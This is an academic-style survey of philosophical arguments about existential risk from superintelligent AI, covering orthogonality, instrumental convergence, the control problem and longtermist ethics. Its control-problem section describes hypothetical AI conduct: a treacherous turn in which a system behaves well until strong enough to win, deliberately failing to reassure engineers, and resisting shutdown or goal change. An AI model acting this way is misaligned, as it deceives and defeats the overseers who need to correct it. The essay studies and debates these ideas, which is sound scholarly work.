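Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A system can use this skill for any purpose, so he concludes that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal the system pursues for its own sake. The exceptions are odd cases, such as a very simple mind, which could not hold a very complicated goal, or a mind that wanted above all to be stupid, which would not stay intelligent for long.

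Immanuel Kant and his followers think that morality is a requirement of reason itself. On this view, someone who reasons well sees that she can't claim a right for herself while denying it to others in the same position, and this gives her a motive to respect their rights. A more rational being would then behave better, and a superintelligence might be the most moral agent ever. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, and his view would support Bostrom.

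But Bostrom doesn't want to depend on Hume. He answers Kant by arguing that a machine could lack whatever part of full rationality makes people moral and still be superb at planning. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his own pain except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom leaves that open, because the man could still plan very well. A Kantian may likewise refuse to call the paperclip machine rational, but the machine would be just as dangerous.

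A more technical version of the Kantian objection comes from metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are. It assumes that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism). Together, these claims seem to imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to act well. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 percent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism.

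Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Internalists already have to explain how a professor could write excellent papers on ethics but have no motivation to behave well. They say that she uses the right words but isn't sincerely judging that she ought to do anything. They would have to say the same about a superintelligence that explained why killing is wrong and then killed everyone. Internalism affects how we should describe such a machine, but it gives us no reason to think the machine is impossible to build.

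Peter Railton, another philosopher, raises an objection that is harder to dismiss because it concerns how minds learn. Drawing partly on research about psychopaths, he suggests that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, a system that developed general intelligence would usually become moral in the process. Dung answers that this would make the system good at moral reasoning, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about its goals. Dung's answer works if responding to a moral consideration means only recognising it. If it also means acting on it, Railton's claim is about goals too, and we need evidence about how AI systems learn to judge whether he is right.

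Dung draws some evidence from how engineers train AI. They train most advanced systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize its score on a measure the engineers choose. Systems can learn to excel at almost any measure, however pointless, and some game-playing programs have learned to collect points by going round in circles. Dung admits that nobody knows whether engineers could choose the measure as freely for a system that had to handle a wide range of complex tasks in the real world.

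Even a complete defence of orthogonality would show only that a superintelligence could have bad goals, so we cannot assume it would be good automatically. Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, complains that people often slide from this claim to the claim that a superintelligence probably would have bad goals. This does not follow, because engineers do not pick a system's goal at random from all possible goals. If bad goals are likely, that must be because good ones are hard to instil, which is part of the control problem.

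### One word, two meanings?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept each of Bostrom's premises on its own but deny that he can combine them. They reduce the argument to two claims, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal (orthogonality). When people defend the first claim, they picture general intelligence, something like a human mind but far more capable, whereas when they defend orthogonality, they mean instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a given goal. If "intelligence" changes its meaning between the two claims, the conclusion does not follow.

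Müller and Cannon then check whether one meaning of intelligence could support both claims. People with general intelligence can reflect on their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of her life, and a far greater intellect should be able to do the same. So orthogonality looks doubtful for general intelligence. Instrumental intelligence fits orthogonality but doesn't seem enough to make a system dangerous. Existing programs play Go far better than any person and threaten nobody, because they never consider anything beyond the board. A Go program could become dangerous only if it considered things outside the game and realised, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off.

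Müller and Cannon imagine a program called AlphaGo+++ that can do this. According to the usual story, it can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent and work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. Yet it supposedly can't think that winning by good play is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

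The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the standard argument was "very much alive and kicking". Dung replies that AlphaGo+++ may well be able to have all these thoughts, but it has no motive to act on the moral ones, because winning at Go is its only goal and it would win fewer games if it gave that goal up. On this reading, "intelligence" can mean a very general ability to understand the world and plan in both claims, so the charge of a double meaning fails.

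Müller and Cannon are still right that people sometimes reflect on their deepest goals, change them, and live by the new ones. Dung offers two possible reasons why machines might differ. Our truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which nobody revises. Or training may fix a machine's goals separately from its reasoning, unlike in human minds. The first explanation is doubtful, since hunger strikers have starved themselves to death for a cause. The second may be true of game-playing programs, but is less clearly true of systems that learn from vast amounts of human writing, much of it about what is worth wanting.

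It is therefore an open question whether an AI system that reasoned as broadly as people do would also revise its goals as people do. Even if it did, people might not be safe. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, and that a superintelligence might come to accept those arguments. They also warn that AI with purely instrumental intelligence could do very great damage.

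### Why would it want resources?

Bostrom lists five things that would help an agent reach almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping the same goal, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources. He allows for exceptions. An agent with good advisers may not need to be intelligent itself, and a sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good and then digests part of its own brain.

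The pursuit of resources matters most to the argument for extinction. People usually stop gathering resources when getting more isn't worth the effort. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence without rivals would have less reason to stop, because gathering more would keep getting easier. Once it could build a spacecraft that makes copies of itself, it could begin to colonise much of the observable universe by launching just one. Even a machine that cared only about its home planet could use the extra material to build defences around it.

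Gallow objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be valuable to have to what would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, a superintelligence whose only goal was to bring its owner a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to conquer the world first, because that would delay the milk.

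Gallow uses decision theory to work out what a superintelligence would probably do. He imagines an agent called Sia and treats her desires as drawn at random from all possible desires. He represents them as a function that gives each way the world could turn out a number, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy her more. If Sia has *n* options and nothing favours any of them, she chooses each with probability 1/*n*. Gallow counts an option as convergent, in a weak sense, if its probability is higher than that. He finds that Sia would be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping her present desires, and acting in ways that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources, and concludes that these results support Bostrom weakly at best.

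The bias towards more choices may support Bostrom's argument more than Gallow allows. Suppose that Sia can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and later choose between three other outcomes. If her desires are random, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite, so there is a 75 percent chance that she keeps running. With ninety-nine later outcomes to choose from, the chance is 99 percent. Gallow stresses that a bias towards more choices is different from a bias towards survival or power, but they are likely to overlap in the decisions that worry Bostrom, such as whether to accept being switched off.

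Random desires are also an odd model of an AI system's goals. Sia could love a world with a million paperclips and hate one with a million and one, whereas similar worlds have similar value under any goal engineers would want to instil. In a reply to critics, Gallow said he wanted results that hold for every decision and asked for a better way of spreading the probabilities. His request is reasonable, and Bostrom's supporters need an answer too. Unless they can say which goals AI systems are likely to have, they can't show that most of those goals would lead the systems to grab resources.

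Other philosophers reject even the bias towards keeping one's present desires that Gallow confirmed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent who abandons a goal does not fail to take the means to a goal it has. Before the change it has not yet failed at anything, and afterwards it no longer has the goal. This may show that dropping a goal isn't irrational. But the machine Bostrom described in 2003 judges every option by the goal it has when it chooses. If its goal is to make paperclips, a future in which it has dropped that goal scores badly, so it would resist the change whether or not the change is irrational.

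### The control problem

People could try to control a superintelligence by limiting what it can do or by shaping what it wants. Muehlhauser and Bostrom have little faith in limits, because these would pit human intelligence against a superhuman one. Even if one team confined its machine, other teams would probably be close behind, and some would be less careful.

Shaping a machine's goals safely requires finding a goal that remains safe however cleverly the machine pursues it. In an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI system with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first the only way to do this is to be useful and pleasant, and the system gets better at both as it becomes more capable. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. The engineers have watched it improve for years and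 seen no sign of this danger in its record.

Bostrom can accept the common objection that a superintelligence would understand that the sponsor didn't mean this. The system would do it anyway, because its goal is to make the sponsor happy, not to respect what the sponsor meant. The objection has become stronger since 2014, because language models learn what people mean from the text they are trained on. Engineers no longer have to spell out every goal exactly, but they still have to make the system act on what it understands.

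Bostrom argues that a long record of good behavior in a closed environment would not show that a system is safe to release, because the system could later make what he calls a treacherous turn. A weak system with bad goals has reason to behave well, because otherwise its makers would switch it off or change it. It would turn on them only once it was strong enough to win. He adds that a system might let itself fail in some reassuring way if it expected the engineers to trust their next design more and give that design a similar goal.

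The treacherous turn makes Bostrom's argument very hard to refute by experiment, which some readers count against it. Suppose engineers think there is a 10 percent chance that their system is treacherous. If a treacherous system would pass every test, the chance is still 10 percent after a thousand passes. But if it would slip up at random in one test out of ten, twenty clean tests lower the chance to about 1.3 percent. Bostrom's worry is therefore most serious for a superintelligence, which would hardly ever slip up, and less serious for the weaker systems that come before it. Engineers could learn from those systems' mistakes unless AI went from harmless to unbeatable too fast for anybody to catch a system misbehaving, so this premise also depends on speed.

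### Kurzweil's hopes and Yudkowsky's fears

Kurzweil's argument starts the same way as Bostrom's but reaches a quite different conclusion. They agree about much of what superintelligence could offer. In 2003 Bostrom expected that it could end disease and poverty, give people indefinitely long lives and let them upload their minds to computers. He concluded that people should build it as soon as possible, though with great care, because it would help them survive other dangers such as weapons based on advanced nanotechnology. He also thought goal preservation could be good, since a truly friendly machine would stay friendly.

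Kurzweil and Bostrom disagree largely about who will have the superintelligence. Kurzweil expects people to connect their brains to computers and gradually merge with their machines, so that the superintelligence of 2045 would be humanity itself, made more intelligent. The orthogonality thesis could then be true without posing much of a threat, because the goals would be human ones, though human goals have sometimes been harmful too. Bostrom worries about a separate agent with whatever goals its designers managed to give it. Kurzweil's scenario requires brain implants to keep up with AI, and at present they are very far behind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, among the optimists. But someone in Amodei's position can't count on people merging with machines in time, and has to hope that engineers solve the control problem.

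*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, is the strongest current statement of the pessimistic view. Bostrom hedges most of his claims, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not. In a 2023 article that Gallow quotes, Yudkowsky had already called everyone's death "the obvious thing that would happen" if someone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions.

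In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to expect an AI system to have bad goals, which the orthogonality thesis does not. Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI system until it behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals directly, and nobody can reliably read from those numbers what it will pursue afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans use contraception and like sweetness enough to have invented sweeteners with no food value. Similarly, an AI system might acquire goals that lead to good behaviour during training but very different behaviour once it has more power. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence by international treaty.

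The comparison is useful but loose, because evolution had no plan and could not inspect its results, whereas engineers can test a system, look inside it and retrain it. Yudkowsky and Soares think these advantages are much too small to make up for the difficulty of the task, and that people will get no second attempt if the first superintelligence goes wrong. Their view is partly a forecast of how well engineers will come to understand AI systems, and it is hard to see how anyone could be as certain of it as they are.

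### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the case for doom to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must reject at least one of these premises, and the three philosophers sort the possible reasons into four "survival stories". In a technical plateau, scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, people stop it by banning the research. In the alignment story, AI systems become extremely powerful, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. In the oversight story, some extremely powerful systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

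Each of these stories is hard to believe with great confidence. A technical plateau is possible, but AI already speeds up AI research, and systems no cleverer than people could still be very powerful if there were billions of them. A ban would work only if every major power kept to it for as long as the technology remained possible, although any of them could gain a military or commercial lead by cheating. Alignment has to succeed even though companies are racing one another and people and AI systems may compete for the same resources. Oversight has to work every time, even though AI systems may be able to hide what they are doing from the people overseeing them.

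Svarc points out in *Defending Alignment* that Cappelen and colleagues are asking about the next few thousand years. If AI systems had a one in a thousand chance of destroying humanity each year, we would have a 90 percent chance of surviving a century but only a 5 percent chance of surviving three thousand years. Any other danger with the same yearly risk would give the same odds. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that nation-states also pose a serious risk of extinction-level catastrophe over such a period. Much of the pessimism therefore comes from the length of the period and from assuming that the yearly risk never falls.

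Vredenburgh observes in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) that people using this method start from humanity's destruction and ask what might prevent it, whereas they normally assume survival and ask what might go wrong. This reversal doesn't change the odds, because humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If each has a 50 percent chance of coming true given that the others have failed, the probability of destruction is one half to the fourth power, or about 6 percent. If each has a 10 percent chance, it is about 66 percent. To get it below 1 percent, someone must give at least one story a chance of more than 68 percent.

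## Why would extinction matter so much morally, even at low probability?

Suppose someone weighs the four survival stories and concludes that AI has a 1 percent chance of destroying humanity. She still has to decide whether that risk is small or intolerable, which depends on how bad extinction would be. Many of the philosophers who call such a risk intolerable are longtermists, who think effects on the far future are among the most important moral considerations today.

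### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99 percent of the world's people and one that kills everyone. He believed the difference between the two wars is "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

With today's population of about eight billion, a war that killed 99% of people would kill 7.92 billion, and a war that killed everyone would kill 80 million more. Parfit argues that the difference between these two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Anyone who counts only deaths has to disagree, but Parfit also counts the future that extinction would prevent. Civilization began only a few thousand years ago, the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and the survivors of the first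 war could eventually rebuild. If this whole possible history lasted a day, Parfit says, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second.

He expected two groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of happiness, and nearly all of that sum lies in the future. The second group cares little about sums of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, and thinks the highest achievements are still to come. A future with a hundred million people might satisfy this group as well as one with ten billion.

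Most people seem to disagree with Parfit. In a survey of 1,251 Britons reported by the British Psychological Society, one group compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter of that group saw a bigger difference between the last two outcomes than between the first two. Respondents may not have been thinking about the next billion years, so the survey doesn't refute Parfit, but longtermists can't treat his verdict as common sense.

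### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the future if humans settled space beyond the Earth. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, 10^23 people could live there at once, and more than ten trillion possible lives would be lost for every second that settlement was delayed. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

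Bostrom argued that this makes reducing the risk of extinction more important than developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny part of the future, whereas extinction wastes all of it. If the future would last a billion years, raising the chance of getting it by one percentage point is worth 1 percent of it, or ten million years. A utilitarian should therefore accept a delay of that length to reduce the risk by one percentage point. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians could replace their usual principle with the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

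### The sum of 2013

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom made a similar argument without space travel or computer minds. He supposed that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years. That makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. He then imagined reducing existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-6 × 10^-2 = 10^-8. The expected gain is:

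10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

This reduction is far too small for anyone to notice, yet it is worth a hundred million lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites an estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, doing the same good with bed nets would cost $500 billion. Häggström, who is himself very worried about AI, recalls in *Full speed ahead!* that he wrote in 2016 of feeling "extremely uneasy" at the prospect of politicians taking Bostrom's claim literally.

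The multiplication is correct, but the argument needs four assumptions. Future lives, including those that may never begin, must count as much as present ones. Their value must add up, so that the last billion lives matter as much as the first. Expected value must be the right guide to action. And somebody must be able to estimate how much an action would change the probability of extinction. The first three assumptions are ethical. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead defends similar assumptions but concedes that the case for making existential risk a priority is "highly sensitive" to them.

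### Does anyone lose by never existing?

A couple with two children who decide against a third have not wronged the child they never had. On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and a child who never exists cannot be worse off. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, argues that, other things being equal, the world without the third child is exactly as good as the world with it. If that is right, it is hard to see why it would be a loss if 10^16 people were never born, though extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed.

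Bostrom considered this person-affecting view in 2003. He estimated that sudden extinction would take an average of forty years of life from each of the roughly six billion people then alive, and put this loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, he wrote, reducing the risk would be very important but "not completely dominating", unless people then alive had some chance of living to enjoy the enormous benefits of settling space.

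Person-affecting views, which count only what is worse for particular people, face what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose a government stores nuclear waste carelessly, and three centuries later a leak kills thousands of people. A careful policy would have changed who met whom and when they had children, so these particular people would never have been born. If their lives were worth living, the careless policy was not worse for any of them. Nearly everyone thinks the government acted wrongly, but someone who holds a person-affecting view can't easily explain why.

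Judging outcomes by the total happiness there will ever be solves this problem, but it implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He looked for a theory that avoided both problems and admitted that he had failed to find one.

So we have no settled theory for deciding whether the first assumption is true. A longtermist might answer that the assumption only needs some chance of being true, since even a 10 percent chance would leave ten million expected lives in Bostrom's sum. But this answer depends on applying expected value to moral theories as well as outcomes, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that expected value is the right rule.

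### Adding up and discounting

The second assumption is false if each further century of human flourishing adds less value than the one before. Someone might think, for instance, that it matters enormously that music exists, but that the ten-millionth century of music would add very little. Bostrom replies that only a significant part of what is good has to accumulate over time. If happiness has any value independent of art and science, there could be a lot of it over a billion years.

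Economists often discount future benefits, and even a modest rate would drastically lower the result of Bostrom's 2013 calculation. At 1 percent a year, the entire future is worth only as much as a hundred undiscounted years, so his 10^16 lives count as only 10^9, and the expected gain falls from a hundred million lives to ten.

But discounting lives merely because they come later is very hard to defend. At the same rate, one death today would outweigh about 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now. Discounting makes more sense for money, since people expect to be richer later, or to account for the chance that humanity will no longer exist. That chance depends on how dangerous future centuries will be.

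### Fanaticism

An expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Choosing by expected value is sensible for ordinary risks, but it leads to strange choices when the stakes can be arbitrarily large. Decision theorists use the term "fanaticism" for letting a tiny chance of an enormous outcome outweigh any certain, moderate good.

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, illustrates it with a choice between two charities. A donor has $2,000, which would certainly save one person from malaria. She could instead fund research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the distant future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, such computers might support blissful minds forever. Even if her money had only a one in 10^100 chance of making the difference, expected value theory would favour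 the research. This would hold even if the same money could save a billion people from malaria.

Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is absurd, but he argues that the alternatives are worse. He takes one of his arguments from Beckstead. A 99.9999 percent chance of saving ten billion lives seems better than saving one life for certain. Another very slight drop in probability seems worth accepting for a vastly larger number of lives, and so on. After about 14 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. If every step was an improvement, this last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. Anyone who rejects this has to say that at some step no number of additional lives could make up for a very slight drop in probability. Wilkinson admits that some people will consider this a minor drawback.

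He then raises a harder problem for one way of avoiding fanaticism, which is to set a ceiling on how much total value can count. Each additional life then matters less the more value there already is. Whether a donor should take a gamble today could therefore depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, although nothing she does can affect them.

These arguments show that rejecting fanaticism has serious drawbacks, but not that the donor should fund the positronium research. Many people will remain more confident that she shouldn't than they are in any general principle about gambles. Wilkinson fairly replies that people are bad at thinking about small probabilities. He cites an experiment in which mock jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in a hundred as with a rate of one in a million.

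Worry about AI doesn't have to be fanatical, though. The 10^-8 in Bostrom's calculation is how much one action reduces the risk, and the catastrophe could be much more likely than that. Someone who thinks the risk is 10 percent, and that governments could halve it, isn't relying on a tiny probability. One donor's effect on the risk may be tiny, but Parfit argues in the same book that people make a serious mistake when they ignore individually trivial effects, as they do with pollution and overfishing.

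The size of the benefit from preventing extinction need not depend on a tiny chance that humanity survives for a very long time. The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low chance of surviving for a billion years.

The charge of fanaticism has more force against the probability estimate, because nobody knows how to measure a change of 10^-8 in the probability of extinction. If the true figure were 10^-12, the expected gain would be 10,000 lives. If the action backfired, as even well-meant safety research can, the gain would be negative. Some people who are very worried about existential risk oppose research on deflecting asteroids, because the same technology could be used to steer one towards the Earth. When the probability is little more than a guess, anyone can make almost any project look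 more valuable than bed nets by multiplying the guess by 10^16 lives.

### How later dangers shrink the prize

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that value adds up and that people should maximise its expected amount. He objects that Bostrom treats the whole future as available once people avoid one catastrophe. To live all 10^16 lives in Bostrom's sum, humanity has to survive ten million centuries. Even a 10^-8 chance of surviving that long requires the risk of extinction to average no more than about 1.8 in a million per century. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, which is roughly 90,000 times higher.

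In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad develops the point with a simple model. Each century of human life has value *v*, and in each century there is the same probability *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk of extinction is 20 percent per century, the expected future after this century is worth only four centuries, compared with 999 at a risk of 0.1 percent. Suppose that each century has value *v* and extinction risk *r*, and that people can reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f* without changing later risks. Their chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*, and surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, which includes the century itself and the expected future after it. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which does not depend on *r*. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent.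 When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut lowers it by more, but there is less expected future to protect.

If we put Bostrom's billion people into this model with a 20 percent risk per century, reducing this century's risk by 10^-8 gains about fifty lives instead of a hundred million. Halving this century's risk would still be one of the best things anybody had ever done, because it would be worth half a century of everyone's life. The model mainly undermines the claim that tiny reductions are worth huge sums.

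Assumptions about risk also affect whether prevention is good value for money. Thorstad recalculates a published estimate for a $250 billion programme against biological catastrophes. On the most favourable of the estimate's three models, the programme cost between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. When he adds a 20 percent total risk per century and assumes that the programme makes only the present century safer, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. His benchmark for the best global health work is about $100 per year of life saved.

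Longtermists can reach much higher estimates of the value of reducing extinction risk if humanity is in what Thorstad calls a "time of perils", with high risk now and much lower risk later. If the risk is 20 percent in each of the next two centuries and 0.01 percent per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. The same cut is worth only 1.6 centuries if the later risk is 1 percent, and about a tenth of a century if the dangerous period lasts for fifty centuries. Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far so soon, because new technology created most of the present danger and people will keep inventing more technology.

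I think his model is overconfident in using a single known level of risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism* compares the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1 percent a year with economist Yew-Kwang Ng's suggestion that this is at least ten times too high. At Stern's rate humanity can expect to last about a thousand years, and at a tenth of it about ten thousand. Someone who finds both rates equally credible should expect 5,500 years, about three times the result of averaging the rates first. Optimistic possibilities count for more in the average because they contain so much more future. The longtermist argument therefore needs only a reasonable chance that later centuries will be safe.

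The chance that the dangerous period ends depends partly on AI itself. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that a superintelligence could end it by managing every other risk. Most of Bostrom's large numbers still hold if a safe superintelligence would do this, but not if a world with superintelligent machines would stay dangerous.

### The case without the far future

None of this is necessary for thinking that a 1 percent risk of extinction is serious. Among the eight billion people now alive, the expected number of deaths is:

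0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

The most likely outcome is that nobody dies, but a 1 percent chance that everyone does amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as now occur from all causes in fifteen months. Reducing the risk from 1 percent to 0.99 percent would save 800,000 expected lives. Saving that many people with bed nets, at $5,000 per life, would cost $4 billion. A government could weigh spending on this reduction in the same way as spending on flood defences or vaccines.

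This argument gives much less support to acting on very low probabilities. Reducing the risk by 10^-8 would save, on average, eighty living people, compared with a hundred million possible people. If the entire risk were one in a billion, the expected number of deaths would be eight. People who care only about those now alive have good reason to worry about extinction from AI if its probability is a few percent, but very little reason if it is minute.

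They also have to count what those people could gain. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that the average person has forty years left. If a safe superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it at once, rather than never, raises life expectancy if the probability *x* that it kills everyone satisfies:

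(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. When Bostrom accounts for the possibility that waiting could make the launch safer, the best delay is typically less than ten years, though it can be much longer when the risk starts high and falls slowly. In 2003 he argued that utilitarians should be willing to wait ten million years to remove one percentage point of risk. The main difference is whose lives he counts. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he says that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct.

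Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, which a surgeon would seek from a patient before operating. Some people with a terminal illness might accept a 20 percent risk of immediate death for a chance at centuries of health, but many healthy parents of small children would refuse. An AI company that launches a superintelligence makes that choice for all of them, even if the expected outcome is good on average.

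The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating AI ethics purely as a matter of risk, partly because some ethical considerations are not about consequences. Consent is one of them. A driver who races past a school wrongs the children even if he hits nobody, because he has no right to risk their lives. By the same reasoning, a company could wrong eight billion people by exposing them to a 1 percent risk of death, even if they all ended up better off.

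People routinely impose small risks on one another, for example by flying aircraft over houses without asking every householder. The usual defence is that the risks are very small, nearly everyone benefits, and public authorities set limits. Britain's safety regulator treats a one in 10,000 chance of death a year as about the most that an industrial activity may impose on a member of the public. A 1 percent risk from a single launch is a hundred times that limit.

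Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A majority can't consent for the people it outvotes, and young children can't consent at all, so he is really asking for a fair decision. Democracies already make such decisions about nuclear power stations, which also endanger people who voted against them, although those people can at least move away.

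## How did these ideas pass from futurist circles into academic philosophy?

Parfit was an established Oxford philosopher when he wrote about extinction in 1984. Most of the people who thought hard about superintelligent machines in the 1990s had no such standing, and they discussed the subject on email lists. Within about fifteen years, some of them were running research centres and publishing in philosophy journals. Critics of the idea of existential risk often hold this history against it.

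### From the extropians to the Singularity Institute

One of the liveliest email lists belonged to the Extropians, a Californian group led by the British-born philosopher Max More. He co-founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and later the Extropy Institute. The Extropians hoped for very long lives, enhanced minds, settlements in space and little government. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson all wrote to the list.

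In 1998 Bostrom and fellow philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. In a later history of the movement, Bostrom wrote that they had wanted "a more mature and academically respectable form of transhumanism", without the cultishness that critics saw in earlier gatherings. The association published a peer-reviewed journal, first called the *Journal of Transhumanism* and later the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. In 2002 the journal published Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, the paper that defined the term.

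Most of the paper is a catalogue of possible disasters. The "bangs", or sudden disasters, include badly programmed superintelligence, nuclear war, engineered disease, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we may be living in. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25 percent, though he called this a subjective opinion. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, a hostile survey of speculation about AI, credits this paper and Bostrom's later ones with helping to establish existential risk studies as a field.

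Yudkowsky was twenty when he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first to build advanced AI. John Burden, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone trace its early years in a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023). Yudkowsky expected the first self-improving system to gain almost absolute power over the world, but he thought programmers could make it "Friendly". He later proposed that such a system should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever their wishes agreed. He left open how much agreement this required. At some point the institute stopped trying to bring advanced AI closer and turned to its dangers.

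From 2006 to 2012 the institute ran the Singularity Summits, which brought futurists together with investors and academics. Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky spoke at the first summit, at Stanford, but so did sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Chalmers spoke at the 2009 summit, a year before he published his analysis of the singularity.

### Oxford and Cambridge

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, with money from the technology author James Martin. The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, so people who had argued about superintelligence in their spare time could now do so as Oxford researchers. Bostrom and Floridi, the founder of information ethics, both later became professors at Oxford.

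The change of vocabulary helped because people like the astronomer Martin Rees could study existential risk without believing in a singularity. In *Our Final Century* (2003), Rees warned that civilisation might not survive the next hundred years. But he put Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond)" the visionary fringe, and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, when Christ is supposed to carry the faithful up to heaven. In 2012 Rees co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which works on AI along with pandemics, climate change and nuclear war.

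### The journals take notice

Chalmers complained in 2010 that academics had largely ignored the singularity, and suspected that its speculative flavour had put them off. His reputation as one of the best-known philosophers of mind helped to change this. His paper gave critics numbered premises to attack, which Kurzweil's books had not. In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published twenty-six responses to it, including ones from Kurzweil and the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

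The volume *Singularity Hypotheses*, which appeared the same year, printed critics' replies after many of its chapters. It also included a chapter by the physicist Theodore Modis called "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen". One of the four editors was James Moor, who had written one of the founding papers of computer ethics in 1985, so at least one founder of digital ethics thought the subject worth a serious book. Moor had also edited *Minds and Machines*, the journal that published Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* in 2012.

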